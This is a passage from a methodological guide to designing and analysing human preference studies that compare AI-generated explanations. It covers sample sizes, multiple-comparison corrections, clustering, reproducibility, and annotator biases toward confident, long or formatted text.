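where the total is the error variance of a single model. The shared part stays however many models the designer adds, just as a lean towards short explanations stays however many items one person judges. On one of the tasks, averaging all 32 models left 44% of a single model's error variance. Independent errors would have left 3%.

A model is more useful for finding items to recheck. Suppose one person judges 100 items, and a model's answers differ on 20 of them. A second person can judge those 20 without seeing either answer, and may catch mistakes such as a misread sheet. These items are probably harder than average, so the designer still needs the random subset of 30 to estimate agreement.

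Correcting only the judgments that differ from the model's would also bias the result towards the model's preferences. If the model tends to choose long explanations, it will flag many wins for short ones but few mistaken wins for long ones. The designer can reduce this problem by also sending the second person an equal number of randomly chosen items on which the model and the first annotator agreed. If the second person overturns as many of these as of the flagged items, the model is no better than chance at finding mistakes.

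## How many comparisons, and how to analyse them

The number of comparisons a study needs depends mostly on how close the two systems are. If annotators prefer one system 80% of the time, a few dozen decisive judgments are usually enough to detect the preference. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the study needs about a thousand.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose annotators make n decisive judgments. Even if neither system is better, system A's share of them will rarely be exactly one half. Near one half, the share has a standard error of about 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 judgments. An analyst who tests at the 5% significance level declares a difference when the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. For a 90% chance of crossing that line (90% power), the true share has to lie another 1.282 standard errors beyond it. The smallest preference margin that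 the study can reliably detect is therefore

δ = (1.96 + 1.282) / (2√n).

Solving for n gives

n ≈ (z for significance + z for power)² / (4δ²) = (1.96 + 1.282)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ².

A designer who accepts 80% power can replace 1.282 with 0.842, which lowers the constant from 2.63 to 1.96. Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments. The formula gives the number of decisive judgments, so the designer has to divide the result by the expected share of decisive judgments to get the total. The table assumes 30% ties and one judgment per pair.

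| True share for the better system | Margin | Decisive judgments | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,050 | 1,500 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 | 375 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 117 | 167 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 | 94 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 29 | 42 |

Detecting a share of 65% requires 2.63 / 0.15² = 117 decisive judgments, or 117 / 0.7 = 167 pairs if 30% are ties. The same formula gives the smallest share that a study of a given size can reliably detect. A study of 42 pairs with 30% ties yields about 29 decisive judgments, and √(2.63 / 29) = 0.30, so it can reliably detect only shares of about 80% or more.

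A study that small can mislead even when it finds a difference. With 29 decisive judgments, a system needs at least 21 wins, or 72%, for a significant result. If annotators' true preference for system A is 65%, A will get that many wins only 26% of the time, and whenever it does, the study will exaggerate A's lead because the observed preference will be at least 72%.

Testing several categories requires even more pairs. If the designer divides the 5% significance level equally among five categories, the constant becomes 3.72, and detecting a 65% share takes 165 decisive judgments, or 236 pairs. Tie rates also differ between categories. If annotators have no preference on factuality in half of the pairs, getting 117 decisive judgments on factuality takes 234 pairs, whatever the tie rate on clarity.

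### How close real systems are

Lee calculated preference margins for many pairs of systems that people had compared, and counted pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less as near-ties. The last column shows the number of decisive judgments needed for 90% power at the median near-tie margin.

| Source of the judgments | What people compared | Near-ties | Median margin | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
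| Chatbot Arena | Chatbot replies to visitors' own questions | 6 of 34 (18%) | 0.072 | 506 |
| MT-Bench | Chatbot replies to a fixed set of questions | 3 of 15 (20%) | 0.037 | 1,878 |
| Pick-a-Pic | Images | 710 of 5,016 (14%) | 0.045 | about 1,300 |
| BigCodeArena | Computer programs | 27 of 66 (41%) | 0.049 | about 1,100 |

The last two figures come from applying the formula to the median margin. The paper gives about 1,600 and 1,364, which again fit 95% power better than 90%.

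Lee says Chatbot Arena budgets are typically 500 judgments or fewer, which would make a typical near-tie hard to resolve. Most comparisons were much easier, with a median margin of 0.321 among the 34 Arena pairs, which takes only 26 judgments to detect. Lee attributes these large margins partly to selection, because clear differences tend to attract more votes. A designer who compares two versions of the same system should probably expect a margin closer to a near-tie.

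The shares of near-ties for images and programs are less reliable, because Lee included any comparison with at least ten decisive judgments. A system that people prefer 70% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of winning only four, five or six of ten judgments, which would make the comparison look like a near-tie.

Lee also tested whether a study could need fewer judgments by using a first batch to find the types of item that separate the systems, then concentrating on those types. This did not help on Chatbot Arena, but on MT-Bench it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%. A result obtained this way no longer describes the full range of items.

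### What a pilot can tell the designer

Lee advises designers to collect 30 to 100 decisive judgments in a pilot, estimate the margin and put it into the formula. If the study would need more judgments than the budget allows, they can choose more uniform items that bring out the difference, or report that the study is underpowered. In Lee's example, one system wins 56% of 50 pilot judgments. The estimated margin is 0.06, so the full study would need about 731 judgments.

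That estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 28 wins out of 50 is about 42% to 69%. If the true share were 69%, 73 judgments would be enough, and if it were 50%, there would be no difference to detect. Lee found that margins after 50 votes correlated at 0.93 with final margins on Chatbot Arena, but the final margins included those 50 votes and many of the differences were large.

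It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest difference that would matter. If a publisher would switch systems only for a preference share of 60% or more, the study needs 263 decisive judgments, whatever the pilot result. The pilot is more useful for estimating the tie rate and the time per pair.

The designer should also fix the number of comparisons in advance. When there is no true difference, an analyst who tests after each fifth of the data and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 will wrongly find one about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

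### A worked study of 42 pairs

Suppose two systems each explain 42 items. Fourteen annotators each judge three items that nobody else judges. They compare the explanations on the five categories from the legal-terms study and can answer "no preference".

The exact sign test drops the ties and computes the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as uneven as the observed one. For factuality, the newer system wins all 20 decisive judgments. The chance that 20 coin flips all land the same way is 2 / 2²⁰, or about 0.000002. For on-pointedness, it wins 21 of 29. The chance of 21 or more heads in 29 flips is 0.012. Doubling this to include equally large leads in the other direction gives 0.024.

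| Category | Wins–losses–ties | Share of decisive judgments | 95% confidence interval | p | Holm's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 20–0–22 | 100% | 83% to 100% | 0.000002 | 0.010 |
| Information richness | 24–7–11 | 77% | 59% to 90% | 0.003 | 0.0125 |
| Relevance | 22–6–14 | 79% | 59% to 92% | 0.004 | 0.0167 |
| On-pointedness | 21–8–13 | 72% | 53% to 87% | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Clarity | 17–10–15 | 63% | 42% to 81% | 0.25 | 0.050 |

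If the systems were equally good and the categories were unrelated, five tests would produce at least one false positive (p < 0.05) in about 23% of studies. Bonferroni's correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.01. Factuality, richness and relevance meet this threshold, but on-pointedness does not.

Holm's correction is usually the better choice, because it gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/5, 0.05/4, 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05 in turn, stopping at the first failure. On-pointedness now passes, because its p-value of 0.024 is just below 0.05/2, or 0.025, but clarity fails. Both corrections work however closely the categories are related.

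On-pointedness passes only narrowly. If one of its 21 wins had been a tie, p would be 0.036 and the category would fail. A report should give the p-value, because "significant after correction" alone would make this result look as solid as the one on factuality. The confidence intervals in the table are uncorrected, so the interval for on-pointedness also makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is.

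The correction has to cover every category on the sheet, including any that the designer would rather not report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore applies it to all the comparisons. A designer who cares most about one category can test it at the full 5% level, but only if they name it as the main one before the study.

The 100% for factuality excludes the 22 ties. The newer system was more factual in 20 of the 42 pairs, or 48%, with a confidence interval of about 32% to 64%.

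### Why five categories are not five results

The newer system's significant wins in four categories are not independent, because the same annotator answered all five questions about the same two texts. If one system happened to write an unusually good explanation of an item, it could win on all five questions. The halo effect and overlapping definitions further increase the correlation between answers.

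Adding up the categories makes the problem worse. The newer system has 104 wins and 31 losses across all categories, and a sign test on those 135 answers would give a far too small p-value, because the study has only 42 pairs. If the five answers about each pair have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the variance of their total is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so the 210 answers carry about as much information as 70 uncorrelated ones.

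Holm's correction limits false positives, but related categories are still not independent evidence. To get one overall result, an analyst can either ask an overall question or count which system won more categories in each pair and run the sign test on those 42 outcomes.

### Short and long versions of one item

Now suppose the 42 pairs come from only 21 items, because each system wrote a short and a long explanation of each. If a system misunderstands a term, it will probably explain it badly at both lengths. The two pairs form a cluster, a group of results that tend to go the same way. Here is one way the on-pointedness results could be distributed:

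| Result for the item's two pairs | Items |
|---|---|
| Newer system wins both | 8 |
| Newer system wins one, the other is a tie | 4 |
| Each system wins one | 1 |
| Both are ties | 4 |
| Older system wins one, the other is a tie | 1 |
| Older system wins both | 3 |

This still adds up to 21 wins, 8 losses and 13 ties, but the newer system is ahead on 12 items, behind on 4 and level on 5. A sign test on the 12 and the 4 gives a p-value of 0.08 instead of 0.024, so the difference in on-pointedness is no longer significant, even without a correction for testing several categories.

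For larger studies, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for standard errors that allows for clusters. Each pair scores 1 if the newer system wins, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie. The formula subtracts the average score from each score, sums the results within each item, then squares those sums and adds them together. The square root of that total, divided by the number of pairs, is the standard error of the newer system's lead. In this example, the lead is 31 percentage points, and allowing for clusters raises the standard error from 11.9 points to 15.2. The formula is accurate only with many clusters, so with just 21 the sign test on items is safer.

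The effect of clustering can be much larger. Miller calculated standard errors with and without allowing for clusters on three tests of language models. Allowing for clusters multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on one reading test, by 3.05 on another where each passage had about 16 questions, and by 1.88 on a mathematics test that repeats every question in ten languages. But Lee found almost no effect on Chatbot Arena, because nearly every question appeared only once for each pair of models.

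Several judgments of the same pair also form a cluster. Ji and colleagues, whose five annotators each compared 100 pairs of explanations, report that their system beat every rival significantly, with p below 0.005. Against GPT-2, it won 40% of judgments on reasonability and lost 27%. Those percentages give a p-value of about 0.0004 if all 500 judgments are treated as independent, but about 0.14 if they come from only 100 independent judgments. The paper does not explain how it counted judgments, but a p-value below 0.005 seems to require treating all 500 as independent.

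The right answer lies in between, because five people provide more information than one. If we use the annotators' kappa of 0.43 as a rough correlation between answers about the same pair, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.43 = 2.7 times as large as for independent judgments, and p is about 0.03. This is some evidence that the system was more reasonable than GPT-2, but much less than the paper suggests.

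An annotator's judgments also form a cluster, because that person's leanings affect all of them. If leanings vary between annotators with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 29 judgments by one person provide only as much information about annotators in general as 14 judgments by 14 different people.

### Mixed-effects and Bradley–Terry models

When annotators and items overlap in complicated ways, a mixed-effects model can handle both kinds of cluster at once. A simple version is

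log-odds that system A wins = β + uᵢ + vⱼ.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of system A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. If A wins 65% of comparisons, the log-odds are 0.62. β is A's general advantage, uᵢ is how much item i favours A, and vⱼ is how much annotator j favours A. The model estimates how widely items and annotators vary and includes this variation when calculating the uncertainty in β. The analyst can also add a term to account for which explanation appeared on the left.

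Such a model suits a study where, say, twelve annotators judge 20 items each and many items have two or three judgments. It adds little to the worked study, where each item has only one judgment. It also can't make up for having only two annotators, because two people are too few to show how much people in general differ.

A mixed-effects model can also test whether the lead is larger for long explanations than for short ones, which comparing two p-values can't do. Suppose system A wins 16 of 21 decisive judgments for long explanations (76%, p = 0.03) and 14 of 21 for short ones (67%, p = 0.19). Only the first result is significant, but a gap this small between the two shares could easily be due to chance.

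The Bradley–Terry model is useful when a study compares three or more systems, but with two it only restates the counts. Suppose each pair of systems receives 100 decisive judgments, and A beats B and B beats C, both by 60 to 40. A is then 1.5 times as strong as B, and B is 1.5 times as strong as C, so A should be 2.25 times as strong as C and win 2.25 / 3.25 = 69% of the comparisons between A and C.

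If A actually beats C by 69 to 31, the model fits, and the comparisons with B make the estimate for A against C more precise, by as much as about 50 extra direct judgments would. But if C beats A by 60 to 40, the preferences go in a circle, and the model would give all three systems the same strength even though every direct comparison had a winner. A report should therefore include the table of direct results. The three comparisons of one item are also related, so the analyst should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole items.

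### No difference found, or no difference?

In the worked study, the p-value for clarity is 0.25, which does not show that the systems are equally clear. The confidence interval runs from 42% to 81%, so the newer system could be slightly less clear or much clearer. With only 27 decisive judgments, the study could reliably detect only a share of about 81% or more. Lee recommends reporting this detectable margin next to the win rate.

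To show that two systems are equivalent, the designer first has to decide which differences are too small to matter. Suppose the systems count as equivalent if the share of comparisons favouring the first is between 40% and 60%. The analyst then tests whether the share is above 40% and whether it is below 60%, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed if a 90% confidence interval for the share lies between those limits.

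If the systems really are equal, a 90% chance of success requires

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.645)² / (4 × 0.10²) = 271

decisive judgments, or about 387 pairs with 30% ties. With limits of 45% and 55%, it requires about 1,080. A study with 27 decisive judgments could not show equivalence within either range, even if they split as evenly as possible.

### When other laboratories repeat a study

Most of the evidence on whether human evaluations give similar results when repeated comes from ReproNLP, a series of projects in which laboratories repeat published evaluations of computer-generated text with new annotators. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, found that only 13% of the papers they considered were suitable for reproduction.

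Results are mixed for the studies that laboratories did repeat. The table draws on *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025). A ranking is a finding about which of two systems did better.

| Material | Category | Annotators' task | Rankings confirmed |
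|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases (two studies) | Preservation of meaning | Choose one of two | 6 of 6 in all four repeats |
| Scientific definitions | Fluency | Score from 1 to 4 | 3 of 3 in both repeats |
| Explanations of fact checks | Coverage | Rank three | 3 of 3, then 1 of 3 |
| Texts from five systems | Fluency | Choose one of two, or a tie | 2 of 4 in both repeats |
| Summaries | Overall quality | Choose one of two | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
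| Scientific definitions | Factual truth | Mark as containing an error or not | 1 of 3 in the only repeat |

In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) had three doctoral students repeat Atanasova and colleagues' ranking of fact-check explanations for coverage. The professionals' explanations again came first on average, followed by those from the system trained to explain and give verdicts. However, one of the three students preferred that system's explanations to the professionals'. In the other repeat, also with three annotators, the professionals' explanations came last. Three people are too few to settle the ranking, even when each judges 40 claims.

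The summaries show how the winner can change between repeats of a study when power is low. The average ranks imply that the first system led by 19 percentage points in the original study and by 6 in one repeat, but trailed by 3 in the other. If each of the 63 to 67 items counts as one judgment, these differences each have a standard error of roughly 10 to 12 points. The repeat with a different winner therefore hardly contradicts the original study, which was itself too small to rank the systems reliably.

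In the fluency study, annotators declared ties in 33% to 40% of judgments in the original, compared with 19% to 23% in one repeat and 28% to 32% in the other. In both of the rankings that failed, "tie" had been the most common answer in the original. Between the original and the repeats, annotators differed more in how readily they chose a winner than in which system they preferred.

The results for factual truth were the least well reproduced. The share of definitions that both annotators marked as wrong ranged from 16% to 67% across the three systems in the original study, but only from 51% to 57% in the repeat. The annotators could look things up, but each study had only two of them. Language models that repeated the task ranked the systems in the same order as the original annotators, so the repeat may have been the unusual result.

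Belz and colleagues report that, across 26 sets of evaluations from 2023 to 2025, scores varied less between repeats when annotators compared texts than when they rated them one at a time. Scores also tended to vary less with more annotators and fewer possible answers. The studies differed in many other ways, so these patterns don't prove that comparison itself made the results more stable. But they suggest that a designer should be more cautious about results from two annotators assigning a difficult category than from fifty making a simple choice.

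### What to report

Filling in a datasheet can prevent many of these omissions. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) provides a form for recording the details of a human evaluation. The form covers how the researchers calculated statistical power, the result and where to find the code. It has separate questions about whether the annotators were experts, whether they were paid, whether the study's authors already knew them and whether any authors took part. It also covers the wording of each category, what annotators saw, and how far they agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers.

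Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form before the study starts, registering it publicly, and updating it only if something unavoidable changes. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists statistical power among the questions researchers can answer beforehand. For a preference study, the registered plan should also state the main category, how to treat ties, how to correct for testing several categories, and the smallest difference that matters.

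Researchers should publish the number of wins, losses and ties for each category, and ideally every judgment, with anonymous codes for the item and the annotator. One team in the 2025 project had to estimate the original scores by counting pixels in a bar chart. Both teams that repeated the study of fact checks had its raw answers, but neither could reproduce the published averages or match the other's figures. Some original annotators had judged about 80 items and others only 39, so it was unclear which answers the averages included.

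For the worked study, a report of the result on clarity could read:

> Annotators found the newer system clearer on 17 of 42 items and the older system clearer on 10, and had no preference on 15. The newer system won 63% of decisive judgments (95% confidence interval 42% to 81%; exact sign test, p = 0.25). Fourteen annotators judged three items each, with one judgment per item, so we could not measure agreement. With 27 decisive judgments, the study had a 90% chance of detecting a difference only if the true share was about 81% or more. The result does not show that the systems are equally clear.

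## When the preferred explanation is not the better one

Annotators may consistently prefer one system's explanations for reasons other than quality, such as a confident tone, extra length or tidy formatting. A large sample and a narrow confidence interval can therefore establish the preference without showing that the explanations are better. Collecting more judgments makes the result look more certain but doesn't remove this bias.

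### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors had little weight in overall scores. They also tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. Five language models wrote 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. The models wrote some texts without any instruction about style and others with a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, or to use simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, a second gave overall scores, and a third rated how assertive and complex each text was.

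Changing the tone might also change how many errors a model actually makes, so the authors checked 300 of the texts themselves. The table shows the share of texts with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers found an error | Authors found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
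| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers missed errors in every kind of text, but far more in authoritative texts. The authors found errors in only half as many cautious texts as authoritative ones, yet crowdworkers marked errors in three times as many. In a comparison on factuality, the more accurate system could therefore lose because it hedges.

The authors checked only about 60 texts per instruction, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. They also knew what they hoped to find. But neither problem easily explains why crowdworkers found errors in 2.2% of the authoritative texts when the authors found them in 24.6%. The instructions told the crowdworkers to look facts up, but they probably had little time to do so. They earned 60 pence a pair and a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent under three minutes checking two texts for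 seven types of error.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). People may reward a confident tone, or good writing may come across as confident. Assertiveness and quality don't always rise together, since people rated Llama 2 13B's texts as more assertive than Command 52B's texts of the same quality.

If the study does not compare tone, the designer can ask both systems to express the same degree of certainty. Otherwise, a few people not otherwise involved in the study can rate how assertive each explanation is. If annotators usually pick the more assertive explanation as more factual, the designer should trust a fact-check over their judgments.

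### Length and formatting

The newest large measurement of length and formatting comes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes that picked a winner. For 127,092 of these votes, each feature's relationship to winning could be estimated after controlling for the other features and for which model wrote the answer. The table shows how the odds of winning change when one answer exceeds the other by one standard deviation on a feature, and the resulting chance of winning for an answer that would otherwise win half the time.

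| Feature | Change in odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |

These effects are small, but they matter when models are closely matched. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

In 44,870 votes on requests to explain something, bold text raised the odds of winning by 26.7%, though that estimate does not control for length. Greater length raised the odds by 44.6% among answers shorter than the median of 691 tokens (words or parts of words), but by only 6.3% among longer answers. Most explanations in preference studies are shorter than that median, so the larger figure is probably the better guide to how length affects them.

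None of this proves that voters were biased, because a longer answer may be more complete and a better model may organise its answers better. If formatting had only misled voters, adjusting for it should have brought the ranking closer to the models' results on tests of ability. Instead, the correlation with a broad index of such tests fell from 0.717 to 0.703, a change well within the margin of error. *compar:IA* (2026) also warns that some visitors to the website may not read both answers carefully. Paid annotators with good guidelines may rely less on appearance.

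Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating bias from quality would require an experiment that changes the presentation but not the content. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) reports a small test that is close to this. Two people compared 30 pairs in which one version had headings, bold text and similar formatting and the other was plain prose. They chose the formatted version in 57% of their 60 judgments, not clearly different from half. Four of the five language models that judged the same pairs chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did.

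The experimental evidence on length is stronger. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read a language model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. For 179 of them, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. People were better at judging whether answers were right when the wording matched the model's confidence, so a designer who removes all hedging to make two texts comparable may be removing useful information.

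### Experts and lay readers

People with different knowledge can disagree about which explanation is more factual, even when they have the same reference material. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) had nine AI experts and eleven lay people read 20 conversations about a system that predicted whether someone should get a loan or was at risk of diabetes. For each conversation, participants rated two replies that explained the prediction, one built from fixed sentence templates and one written by a language model. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

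| Category | Experts, template | Experts, language model | Lay people, template | Lay people, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |

The experts found the templates more accurate. The paper's abstract states that lay people found the language model more accurate, but the 0.20-point difference in their ratings could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). The safer conclusion is that the lay people did not see a difference that the experts saw. Pooling the two groups would have given averages of 4.03 for the templates and 3.80 for the language model, which describe neither group well.

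The largest gap concerned charts showing how much each fact about a person had contributed to the prediction, which the language model sometimes misread. Experts rated its replies about the charts 2.35 for correctness and the templates 4.55. Lay people rated them 3.29 and 3.91, but still preferred the language model's replies overall. A technical fault hid some of the charts from participants, so the researchers had to recruit more people for part of the study.

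Even the experts hardly agreed about which replies contained errors. Krippendorff's alpha for factual correctness was 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among lay people, even though Feustel and colleagues calculated it from only the three people in each group who agreed most. Under the guidelines, everyone had to count any information not found in the reference material as incorrect, but it is often unclear what claims a short conversational reply contains.

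The experts also rated the language model's replies as more useful and more plausible, despite the errors they had found. Hiring experts is therefore not enough if they judge only which explanation is better. The templates were stiff and technical, which probably exaggerated the language model's lead in both ratings.

### Claims that annotators cannot check

If annotators can't check a claim, their answers about factuality show only what sounded accurate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* is the clearest recent experiment on people in this position. It recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave them problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned a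 bonus for telling which were right.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either the text the model generated while working on the problem, a summary of that text, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. Participants also said whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

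| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Model's working | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

People accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they saw. The paper concludes that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help. The evidence for this is weak, because each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54.2% to 58.0% with one-sided explanations and fell to 46.9% with arguments on both sides, but both changes could be due to chance. One-sided explanations also raised acceptance of right answers more than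 of wrong ones. The ratings of helpfulness differed much more. People found the one-sided explanation helpful far more often than the model's working, but judged answers no more accurately with it (58.3% correct, compared with 60.4%).

Showing people sources may help. The same paper summarises a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and others, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But sources can also create false confidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true with the help of retrieved passages, a model's explanation or both. On the judgments they got wrong, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was higher with the passages than with the explanation alone.

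To reduce guessing, a comparison sheet can offer "I could not check this" as a separate answer on factuality, which keeps these cases out of the ties. It can also require annotators who call an explanation less accurate to copy out the false sentence. Someone who chose Explanation B about stale bread would then have to find a false sentence in Explanation A, and a checker could quickly see that Explanation A contains none.

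### Preference and usefulness

An explanation can be accurate and still not help anyone. To test whether people prefer explanations that help them, a study must measure both preference and helpfulness, as Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) did in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They had language models write two plans, or step-by-step instructions for reaching an answer, for each of 300 questions, half on mathematics and half on trivia. The plans did not reveal the answers.

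The 126 participants first chose which of two plans they expected would help them answer more quickly and accurately. They then received one of the two at random and had three minutes to answer, with a calculator or a web search available. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts. They combined accuracy and speed into one measure of helpfulness that adjusted for differences in skill.

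The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52.0% of the mathematics questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. These figures probably understate how well people can choose, because each plan had only about seven attempts. With so few, luck will often decide which of two nearly equal plans looks more helpful. With 150 questions of each kind, the figures also have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

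A second test avoids the problem of deciding which plan was more helpful. Because plans were assigned at random, some people worked with the plan they had chosen and others with the one they had rejected. They generally did about equally well either way. So different people needing different plans does not fully explain the weak link between preference and helpfulness.

Balepur and colleagues also examined the 129 questions on which most people had preferred the less helpful plan. One question was how many three-point shots a basketball player averaged per game, given 345 points in 15 games and a fixed number of other shots in each. Most people preferred a plan based on the season's totals, but only 30% of those who used it answered correctly. Everyone who used the other plan, based on a single game, got it right. On a question about a film director, people preferred a plan with a step to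 look for the "biggest box office hit". Typing that into the search tool led several of them to an irrelevant page, a problem nobody could have seen just by reading the plan.

People tended to prefer shorter plans, whereas visitors to the French website tended to prefer longer answers. A designer therefore can't assume that people always prefer longer explanations, or correct for length by subtracting a standard amount. Someone about to carry out ten steps has good reason to want fewer, but for the mathematics questions the number of steps had no measurable effect on how helpful a plan was.

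Other research has found the same gap with decision-support tools. Schuff and colleagues describe an experiment by Zana Buçinca and others in which people rated one of two systems as more helpful and trustworthy but performed significantly better with the other.

People sometimes do prefer the more useful explanation. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), people rated explanations of how to get across a map. They gave higher ratings to explanations that a computer model estimated would guide someone more reliably and efficiently, and this held after controlling for length. People may be better at judging usefulness in this task because they can trace the route in their heads as they read. Predicting which explanation of a legal term will help with a later case is much harder.

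### Preference and faithfulness

Annotators can't judge faithfulness from the text, but they often feel that they can. In the experiment with exam problems, annotators said in 83.0% of responses that the one-sided argument helped people understand how the AI had reached its answer. But a different model had written that argument afterwards, so it was not a record of the AI's reasoning. Annotators called the working helpful in only 56.5% of responses, although it came from the model that had produced the answer. Such working isn't necessarily a faithful record either.

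An explanation that reflects how a system works should help people predict what the system will do next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. If the researchers had only asked whether the explanations were enlightening, they would have had no reason to suspect that accuracy had barely improved.

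Optimising explanations for preference alone can make them less faithful to the model they explain. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) studied coloured maps meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a classifier. They trained a model to predict people's ratings of these maps, then used it to adjust how the maps were made. In one example, optimising only for the predicted rating raised it from 4.13 to 4.32, but a measure of faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033, and the map began to highlight areas that had not mattered to the classifier.

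In their second example, though, faithfulness barely changed. When the researchers picked the map with the highest predicted rating for each image, average faithfulness was 0.063, slightly above the 0.058 average for all the methods. Preference and faithfulness therefore don't always conflict, but a designer who needs faithful explanations has to measure faithfulness separately.

### When preference is the right measure

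People's preferences are sometimes exactly what the designer needs to know. If a publisher wants definitions that readers find pleasant and easy to read, the readers are the authority, and their preference for bold text or short sentences counts as a finding. The same is true if a company wants to know which of two equally accurate explanations its customers will choose.

Schuff and colleagues point out that people won't use an explanation they dislike, even if it would help them. Balepur and colleagues warn that optimising only for helpfulness could become paternalistic. They suggest making helpful text more appealing, which requires measuring both helpfulness and preference.

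Preference questions have to be narrow, even when they are about readability. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared two kinds of explanation for the behaviour of smart home devices. Causal explanations say why something happened, and counterfactual ones say what would have had to be different. When asked a single question about preference, people did not strongly favour either kind. They found the language of the causal explanations easier, but often found the information in the counterfactual ones more valuable. They favoured causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change the outcome.

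Schuff and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which lay people found easy scientific arguments more convincing than difficult ones, and became less aware of the limits of their own knowledge. Researchers studying explanations for the general public might therefore ask which explanation is easier to read, but they should not treat the answer as a measure of how much readers understood.

### Checks to build into a study

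Planted errors show how often annotators notice false statements. Someone who knows the subject adds one error to an explanation without changing its length or tone. In Explanation A about bread, they could replace "starch" with "gluten". Half the annotators then compare the original with the other system's explanation, and the other half compare the altered version with it. The original and altered versions should not appear side by side, because the changed word would stand out.

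Suppose system A wins on factuality in 60 of 100 judgments of the original pairs and 45 of 100 judgments of the altered pairs. If system B's explanations have no errors, everyone who noticed the planted error should have switched to B. Only about 15 of the 60 did, so annotators noticed roughly a quarter of the errors. With samples this small, the true figure could be anywhere from almost none to nearly half. Writing half the errors in a confident tone and half in a cautious one would also test for the effect Hosking and colleagues found. The designer should exclude the altered pairs from the main results and tell annotators afterwards which statements were false.

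Comparing explanations of similar length helps show whether a system's lead depends on length. Suppose system A wins 65% of 150 decisive judgments, but only 25 of the 50 that come from pairs with nearly equal word counts. The 95% confidence interval for those 50 is about 36% to 64%, so length probably accounts for part of the lead. The matched items may differ in other ways, such as being simpler to explain. To rule that out, the designer can add a few true but uninformative sentences to A's explanations and show these versions to some annotators. If A's share of wins rises, annotators are rewarding length itself.

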